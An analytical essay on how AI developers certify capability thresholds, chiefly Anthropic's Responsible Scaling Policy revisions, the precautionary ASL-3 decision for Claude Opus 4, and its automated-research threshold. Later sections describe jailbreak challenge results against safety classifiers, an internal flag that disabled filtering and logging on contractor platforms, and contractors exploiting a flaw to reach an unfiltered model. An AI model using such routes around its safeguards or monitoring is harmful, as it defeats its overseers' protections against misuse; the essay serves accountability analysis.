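The five levels work well enough as communication. When Altman put o1 at the start of Level 2 and predicted a quick move to Level 3, he was telling people to expect agents soon. That could be useful to them without an exact threshold for Level 2, because no decision depended on it. Certification, however, has to support a decision, so people who rely on it need to know what the system did to earn the rating and what the developer must now do differently.

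In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7, 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training and experiments it analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed, but the restriction affected what they could do with Astra. OpenAI announced no new restriction when it reached its research-intern goal a month later. It also did not explain how the intern compared with the AI self-improvement thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, although both concern how much AI contributes to research.

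Level 3 could become a certification without much change to its description. OpenAI would need to choose a set of multi-day tasks in advance, preferably with help from people who had not built the model, and set a pass mark, such as 80% completed without intervention. It would also have to decide how confident it needed to be that the model's true success rate was above that mark. If a model completed 84% of 200 tasks, its true success rate would probably lie between 79% and 89% (a 95% confidence interval). The model would pass if only the observed score counted, but fail if OpenAI had to be confident that the true rate was above 80%. A named person or committee would then decide whether the model had reached Level 3, and a rule written beforehand would set out the consequences, such as closer monitoring of any agent that runs for days.

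Consequences would also change which answer OpenAI wanted. Its public promise of an intern by September 2026 gave it good reason to conclude that it had built one. If success had meant a costly pause, it would have had a reason to conclude the opposite, and perhaps to publish less about how its agents were performing. A certification would therefore need stronger safeguards against conclusions that suit the company than a progress report does.

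OpenAI's leaders now favour tying obligations to AI progress, at least when they apply across the industry. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI argued that AI companies should have to track publicly their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Kahn reported that, in an essay published the same day, Pachocki called for the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. In November, Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies jointly cap the intelligence of their systems and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Enforcing such a cap would require a way to tell when a system was approaching it, which OpenAI's five levels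 do not provide.

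## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive reach a decision

Anthropic has a written procedure for deciding whether a model has reached one of its capability thresholds, while OpenAI has none for its five levels. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally make the decision. The company has rewritten the procedure twice since 2023, each time leaving more to their judgement.

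### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Both people known to have served as RSO are co-founders of Anthropic who held another senior job there at the same time. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, held the post for the first year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Anthropic does not appear to have named anyone since, so Kaplan probably still holds the post. When he took over, the company was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams that carry out the policy.

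The original RSP (Anthropic, 2023) gave the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the fairly narrow job of making sure the company kept its commitments and reporting any shortcomings to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) every quarter. The job is now much bigger, with six duties listed in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be the latest. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and checks major contracts against the policy. The RSO also handles reports of violations, makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work gets enough resources.

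That last duty gives the RSO a lot of power, because many of the policy's tests use phrases such as "significantly more capable" rather than numbers. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, was more explicit. If its wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next version. Version 2.2 also gave the RSO a seventh duty, to tell the board promptly about any violation that posed a material risk. Anthropic still promises to tell the board, but no longer makes this the RSO's responsibility.

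The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Since a decision needs approval from both, either can presumably block it.

### Tests fixed in advance

Under the 2023 policy, decisions depended largely on test results. Anthropic wrote some of the tests into the policy. For example, a model that succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. If a model reached a limit like this and the next level of protections was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, but it had to update the policy with the board's approval before resuming training.

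Anthropic's rules also required it to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning once a model reached a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model with 1 unit of effective compute only just avoids setting off the warning, the danger begins at about 6 units. Anthropic tests again at 4, before the model becomes dangerous. But this works only if the sixfold buffer is real and the tests draw out everything the model can do.

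In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of these rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy could be read as requiring.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
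- In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which Anthropic used to improve the tests, but the missing techniques are more worrying. If a model solves a task on 20% of single attempts, it will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a tester who allows only one attempt could badly underrate it. The missing buffer also undermined the reason for thinking a fourfold testing interval was safe. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underrated its models, but outsiders could not verify this.

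Anthropic concluded from its review that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it was following them. It began keeping a systematic record of gaps in its testing techniques. It also doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer, because it did not think the science of testing could support such a precise figure. The company deserves credit for publishing failures that outsiders could not have found, but it dealt with two of the four failures by relaxing the rule it had broken.

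### Version 2 and the written argument

The October 2024 policy replaced the fixed tests with the rule-out standard, partly because Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing so often that it no longer thought the board could practically approve them in advance. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now judged whether staff had made the case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

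Under version 2.2, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had assessed in full. A model met this test if its effective compute had grown fourfold in risky fields, or if six months of improvements in training and use had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time. In a full assessment, staff worked out who might misuse the model and how, tested a version without its safety training, and estimated how much the model might improve before the next round. They aimed to finish all this, including the decision, within about a month.

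Staff then wrote a Capability Report, which set out the evidence, argued that the thresholds were still far enough away and recommended whether to release the model. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any comments on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward", but they did not need either body's approval.

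If the argument failed, staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the stronger protections were good enough and submit it to the same two people. They could also approve temporary measures that offered the same assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would have to replace a released model with a weaker one or, if the problem was the risk of theft, delete the model's weights. It expected to need these steps rarely.

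Colleagues and outside experts could criticise the reports, but their criticism would mainly be used to improve later assessments. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would only "likely" ask for comments before deciding, and only on high-stakes issues.

A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that safety measures now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". The commenter also thought little of the 2023 rules, because Anthropic could decide afterwards that a test had been too strict. Under those rules, however, Anthropic needed the board's approval to replace a test that a model had triggered. From October 2024, the two executives could accept or reject the whole case and then tell the board.

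The rule-out standard was stricter about doubtful cases, however, because a model that narrowly avoided triggering the 2023 tests had needed no new protections. Whether the new standard made Anthropic more careful depended on how demanding Amodei and Kaplan were.

### What an AI Safety Level now means

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Even in 2023, when it classified its model Claude 2 as ASL-2, it said in a footnote that the term mainly meant a set of protections.

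Anthropic could describe a model with one number when each level of danger required a single package of protections. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy split that package into a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft. Some dangers required only one of these. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, for example, needed ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 deployment protections. Calling it an ASL-3 model would have been misleading, so the levels now describe only protections.

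Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It did so in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, about two months before it first put ASL-3 protections in place. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into groups that match a numbered level, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only for protections it already has.

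### The rewrite of February 2026

In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was adopting the RSP "unilaterally", and suggested that the policy's most notable part was the commitment to pause if safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and turned many of the requirements for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by governments, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.4 instead recommends roughly this standard for every leading developer, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. For such a model, the company plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development work, and publish its findings, with outside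 review.

Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite besides its worry about leaving AI development to less careful rivals, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They write that under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have brought very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that this possibility was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. There is no evidence that the incentive affected this decision, but it would be most likely to affect a subjective judgement in which one of the answers is expensive.

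Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

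Anthropic still promises to delay work in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading rivals have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation applies, and it warns that it often won't have enough information to tell.

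The rewrite also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways round its own filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. This target is much clearer than most because it has a deadline and a comparison group, although Anthropic made the comparison itself. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

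### The procedure under version 3.4

The main document is now the Risk Report, which covers many models at once. Amodei and the RSO still make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. The table compares this procedure with the previous one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A notably more capable model | The calendar: a Risk Report every three to six months |
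| Who drafts | Anthropic staff | Anthropic's subject experts |
| Who comments | Staff and outside experts, possibly after the decision | Staff, and usually trusted outside experts, before the decision |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO, with one exception |
| Who is only told | Board and LTBT, before the company goes ahead | Board and LTBT, "promptly" after approval |

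Critics inside the company now have a better chance of changing a decision, because the executives receive their comments along with the report. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's assessment of misaligned AI. The board and trustees are worse off, because they may now learn of a decision after the company has begun to carry it out. Under version 2.2, they had a chance to object before Anthropic acted.

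Another weakness is that the policy does not require the steps in the table for risk analyses published between Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish such an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The RSO's general duty to approve development and release decisions still applies. Anthropic can also make determinations between reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated-research threshold.

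### When the board and trustees must approve

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the danger its models add to that already posed by other developers' models. Suppose staff find that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon and determined users can bypass its filters. Anthropic might still argue for releasing it because a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker filters. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report.

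When such an argument plays a smaller role in the decision, Anthropic only has to explain its reasoning. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies partly on the argument, it must compare its models and protections with those of its rivals in the report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits justify going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

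Anthropic does not define "major". A sensible test would be whether the decision would still stand without the argument about rivals. But the RSO interprets the policy, so one of the two people whose power the exception limits also initially decides whether it applies. The board and trustees see the report afterwards and could object that they should have had a vote.

In 2023, Anthropic rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models made it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI. Version 2 of its policy added a footnote that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The footnote was attached to the rule on policy changes, which needed the board's approval but only consultation with the Long-Term Benefit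 Trust (LTBT). Compared with version 2, the trustees now have a stronger formal role when Anthropic relies on this kind of argument, but Anthropic can do so without changing the policy.

### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the footnote to get out of it, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. The third option, which they preferred, was for Anthropic to drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks.

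They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, but had changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could lower them if its rivals did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Both policies might lead to the same protections if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, but it will often be unsure, and then the starting point matters a great deal.

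They worried most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway probably won't. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness, and that Anthropic would still be assessing its own work. They suggested, among other things, requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level. This would place little burden on Anthropic and would close the gap in the current procedure, in which the board votes only if the executives have relied heavily on what rivals are doing.

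Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics by the loss of the commitment, partly because they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause. Since April 2026, the policy has stated clearly that the company may pause even where no rule requires it. On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The 2023 commitment went further because it also covered training, which could not resume until the required protections were in place.

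## The precautionary ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. Under the policy then in force, Amodei and Kaplan had to decide whether staff had shown that the model was far enough below a capability threshold for helping people make weapons. They decided that staff had not shown this, but they also did not find that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic called the new protections a "precautionary and provisional action". Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the announcement and ask how exactly Anthropic came to this conclusion.

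### A threshold without a number

The threshold, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly" help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic compares what these people could do using the model with what they could have done using the online resources available in 2023. It assumes that they start without specialist expertise but have funding and up to a year. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure where to draw the line, and it has not set a numerical cutoff. It instead keeps a list of abilities that would call for stronger protections, but the list is confidential, so outsiders cannot check a model against it.

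Before Anthropic knew how its next top model would perform, it had planned to use stronger protections on it. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections working before a model needed them and expected they would need refining in use. Opus 4 would therefore probably have launched with ASL-3 protections even if its results had been more reassuring.

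### What the tests found

The evidence appears mainly in the system card, a developer's published account of its tests on a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), testers examined several versions of Opus 4 saved during training, including some without safety training. They reported the best score any version achieved to Amodei and Kaplan, which was a sensible precaution.

The most direct test was an "uplift trial", which measures how much better people do with an AI model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as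 the control group, below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk of 2.8 times, according to *Primers • Claude 4*.

Opus 4 was under the limit, but not by enough to settle the matter. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* discusses the control group's score of 25%, which puts the Opus 4 group's score at about 63%. If the control group had averaged 22% instead, the Opus 4 group's score would have been 2.9 times as high as the control group's, which is over the limit. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

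Most of the other tests did little to settle the question, as the table shows.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | How Anthropic read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.53 times the control group | 1.70 times | Acceptable up to 2.8 times |
| Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.64 | Opus 4 raised concern; Sonnet 4 stayed below the mark |
| Virology questions with images | Above the experts' average of 22.1% | Also above | Uninformative, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts |
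| 33 questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 | Beat experts on 17 | Well below the mark of 27, but the grading was unreliable |
| Designing DNA that is usable and evades screening | Never managed both | Never managed both | Below the mark |

Anthropic also relied on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the models. According to a system card passage quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, these testers "noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway" with Opus 4. They also found that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Others can't easily check this impression, but people who had tested many earlier models were well placed to form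 it.

The results do not show that Opus 4 could enable a science graduate to make a bioweapon, because the trial measured only written plans, and a person with a good plan may still be unable to build a working weapon. But the results also do not show that the model was safely below the threshold, which Anthropic's rule required. The rule was right for this case because adding unnecessary protections does far less harm than releasing a dangerous model without them.

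Kaplan described the risk more bluntly in public than the formal determination did. Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Kaplan told the magazine that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". His statement is still consistent with Anthropic being unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

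### Precautionary, provisional and compulsory

"Provisional" meant that Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and could return it to ASL-2 if the weaker protections turned out to be enough. "Precautionary" is more likely to mislead, because it suggests that Anthropic was doing more than its policy required. Under its rule-out standard, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 protections once it conceded that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, even though it was still unsure how capable the model was.

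Anthropic had foreseen this, warning in a footnote to the policy that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out. The policy set no deadline for finishing the evaluation, so such a period could last a long time.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, is the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme that has moderate resources and its own experts. One biosecurity specialist spent two days questioning versions of the model without safety training and found that they gave some help, about as much as Sonnet 3.7. On four of six sets of computational biology tasks, Opus 4 scored clearly below the level at which Anthropic would have started to worry. The evidence was fairly thin, but all of it suggested that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4, which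 is a much higher threshold than the one for ASL-3.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day, stayed under ASL-2. Unlike the precautionary decision for Opus 4, this one rested on a finding that the model had not improved enough in the relevant areas to need a higher standard. The finding seems sound. Sonnet 4 trailed Opus 4 in the uplift trial and on both virology tasks, the tests in the table that still separated the models. Its uplift score would have exceeded the limit only if the control group had averaged about 15% rather than 25%.

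The contrast also suggests that the rule-out standard still affected decisions in 2025, since applying it led to different conclusions about two models tested at the same time. But no single test decided the matter. Both models were under the limit in the uplift trial, and their results on the second virology task were fairly close, so the different conclusions depended on how Amodei and Kaplan weighed the evidence as a whole.

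### Which insiders the security standard covered

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to certify. ASL-3 security covers theft of a model's weights by criminals, terrorists, rival companies and the company's own staff, among others. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard still covered other employees, who could reach the weights less easily.

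Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It thought the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the filters than because someone stole the model. Few employees were capable of stealing a model, so it judged that employees made little difference to the risk.

The flaw in this argument is that one thief might be enough to make the model available to everyone without safeguards. If an employee copied the weights and posted them online, Anthropic could not take them back. Anthropic warned in its report on the new protections that thieves could run a stolen model outside the company's monitoring and safeguards.

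The policy texts therefore support the charge that Anthropic weakened the standard, but not that it did so secretly. The company listed the change in the changelog and on its public policy page, though it understated the change by calling it "a minor revision" there. The timing suggests that Anthropic doubted it could meet the older wording by launch day, but there is no direct evidence of this. To access the weights, these employees still had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval each time.

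The company narrowly met another part of the standard. It had expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of employees, and 5.2% were working on security or related jobs.

### Had Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 first?

On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning its 2023 commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely argued that Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model but had not publicly defined ASL-4.

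An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level.

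Lovely was right about the substance. Version 2.2 describes the abilities that would require ASL-4 protections, but it includes no warning-sign tests for them and leaves the details of the protections against weapons risks to "a future update". The spokesperson's reply was also incomplete, because Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, not in the October 2024 revision.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic openly states in the changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment, and gives a reason. But the summary on the policy page describes the March changes as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, discusses the change.

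A commenter on the forum version of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether the company had technically kept its promise to prepare for the next level, because it had never found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. This defence is weak because the promise is most useful when a developer is unsure how capable its model is, and Anthropic's own policy required it to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold.

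Anthropic's better defence is that it could judge Opus 4 to be well below CBRN-4 without knowing what protections CBRN-4 would require. But without agreed tests, the company had more freedom to decide what would count as reassuring. For example, it had no clear pass mark for a set of creative biology questions and treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, which Anthropic considered close enough.

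### What Anthropic certified about its filters

Anthropic had to certify its safeguards as well as rate the model. Its policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledges that other interpretations would require more. Anthropic therefore wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that its own safeguards met it.

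The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous ones. Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on stopping "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average.

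These results are encouraging, but they come from an earlier system. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and blocked fewer innocent requests, which could make them easier to bypass. At launch they covered only biological weapons, which the company believed posed the vast majority of the risk. Outsiders soon demonstrated attacks on the model involving chemical weapons, but *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes a reply saying the strongest protections did not yet cover these weapons.

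Anthropic exempted some users who had legitimate reasons to work without the classifiers. It wrote that it vetted them manually, checking whether their organisations were legitimate and how well they protected information. It considered an attacker unlikely to exploit these exemptions.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run on traffic from the platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released a model behind ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

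A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers, which helps explain why nobody noticed for so long. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, whose work is to ask a model dangerous questions.

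Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from official red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few conversations whose content could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

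Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, but staff read only 8% of the 378 red-teaming conversations, where an attacker working as a red-teamer would have been hardest to spot. If five of those conversations had belonged to an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The shortness of the conversations is not very reassuring either, because the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges, and an attacker could have spread dozens of questions over many short chats.

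In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It has now changed that rating to "low", which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The reason for the change is more troubling than its size, because Anthropic, as quoted by The Next Web, thinks the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

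The May 2025 certification was therefore wrong about this traffic from the start. Anthropic's standard allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored records, gave equal assurance. The contractors had passed only their vendors' checks, and no reviewer saw their conversations.

Tests of the classifiers could not have revealed the problem, because they measured only how well the classifiers worked on the messages that reached them. A classifier that blocks 99% of dangerous requests offers no protection against an attacker who can find a route around it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), said that if he were told someone had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Anthropic could have found the gap within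 days by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number the classifiers checked.

The same platforms had another failure. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

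### How Anthropic classified later models

Anthropic appears never to have finalized its finding on Opus 4. It kept ASL-3 protections on its top models and began testing for the next threshold. By August 2025, when it released a slightly improved version of Opus 4, its biological tests were mainly meant to rule out ASL-4, judging by its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. In a later article about its testing, Anthropic still described the original decision as precautionary.

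Anthropic has since renamed its weapons thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. That wording is still not a finding that the model can significantly help a novice. Users get the same protections either way, but more than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still had not told the public definitively whether its models had crossed the threshold.

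Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind, and thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence would have made it very hard to rule out that the models met the old one.

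## How Anthropic judged whether AI was doubling its pace of progress

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, a judgment based on what it expected from future models. In February it had judged that its models had not reached the threshold, and had rated the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of automation as "very low". Between the two judgments, Anthropic revised the threshold twice, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

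### What counts as meeting the threshold

The threshold covers AI that can fully automate the work of large, top-level research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it is easier to measure and today's models are probably best at it. Faster AI research could also quickly bring on the other dangers.

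Anthropic can meet the threshold by passing either a replacement test or an acceleration test. It passes the replacement test if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. If the employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would presumably pass.

The acceleration test requires two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall are improving at double the normal rate. That means twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a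 general rise in productivity. Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective compute ninefold (3 × 3). Because yearly gains multiply, a developer moving at double speed would achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold increase.

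If computing power in the example still only triples, because AI can't build data centres any faster, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold increase (81 ÷ 3). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so AI would have to triple the pace of research on algorithms to double the pace of progress overall. Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore not be enough, and Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results.

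Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if the calculation is right, Anthropic could have been well short of the threshold, because the threshold depends on how fast the models improve.

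### How the wording changed

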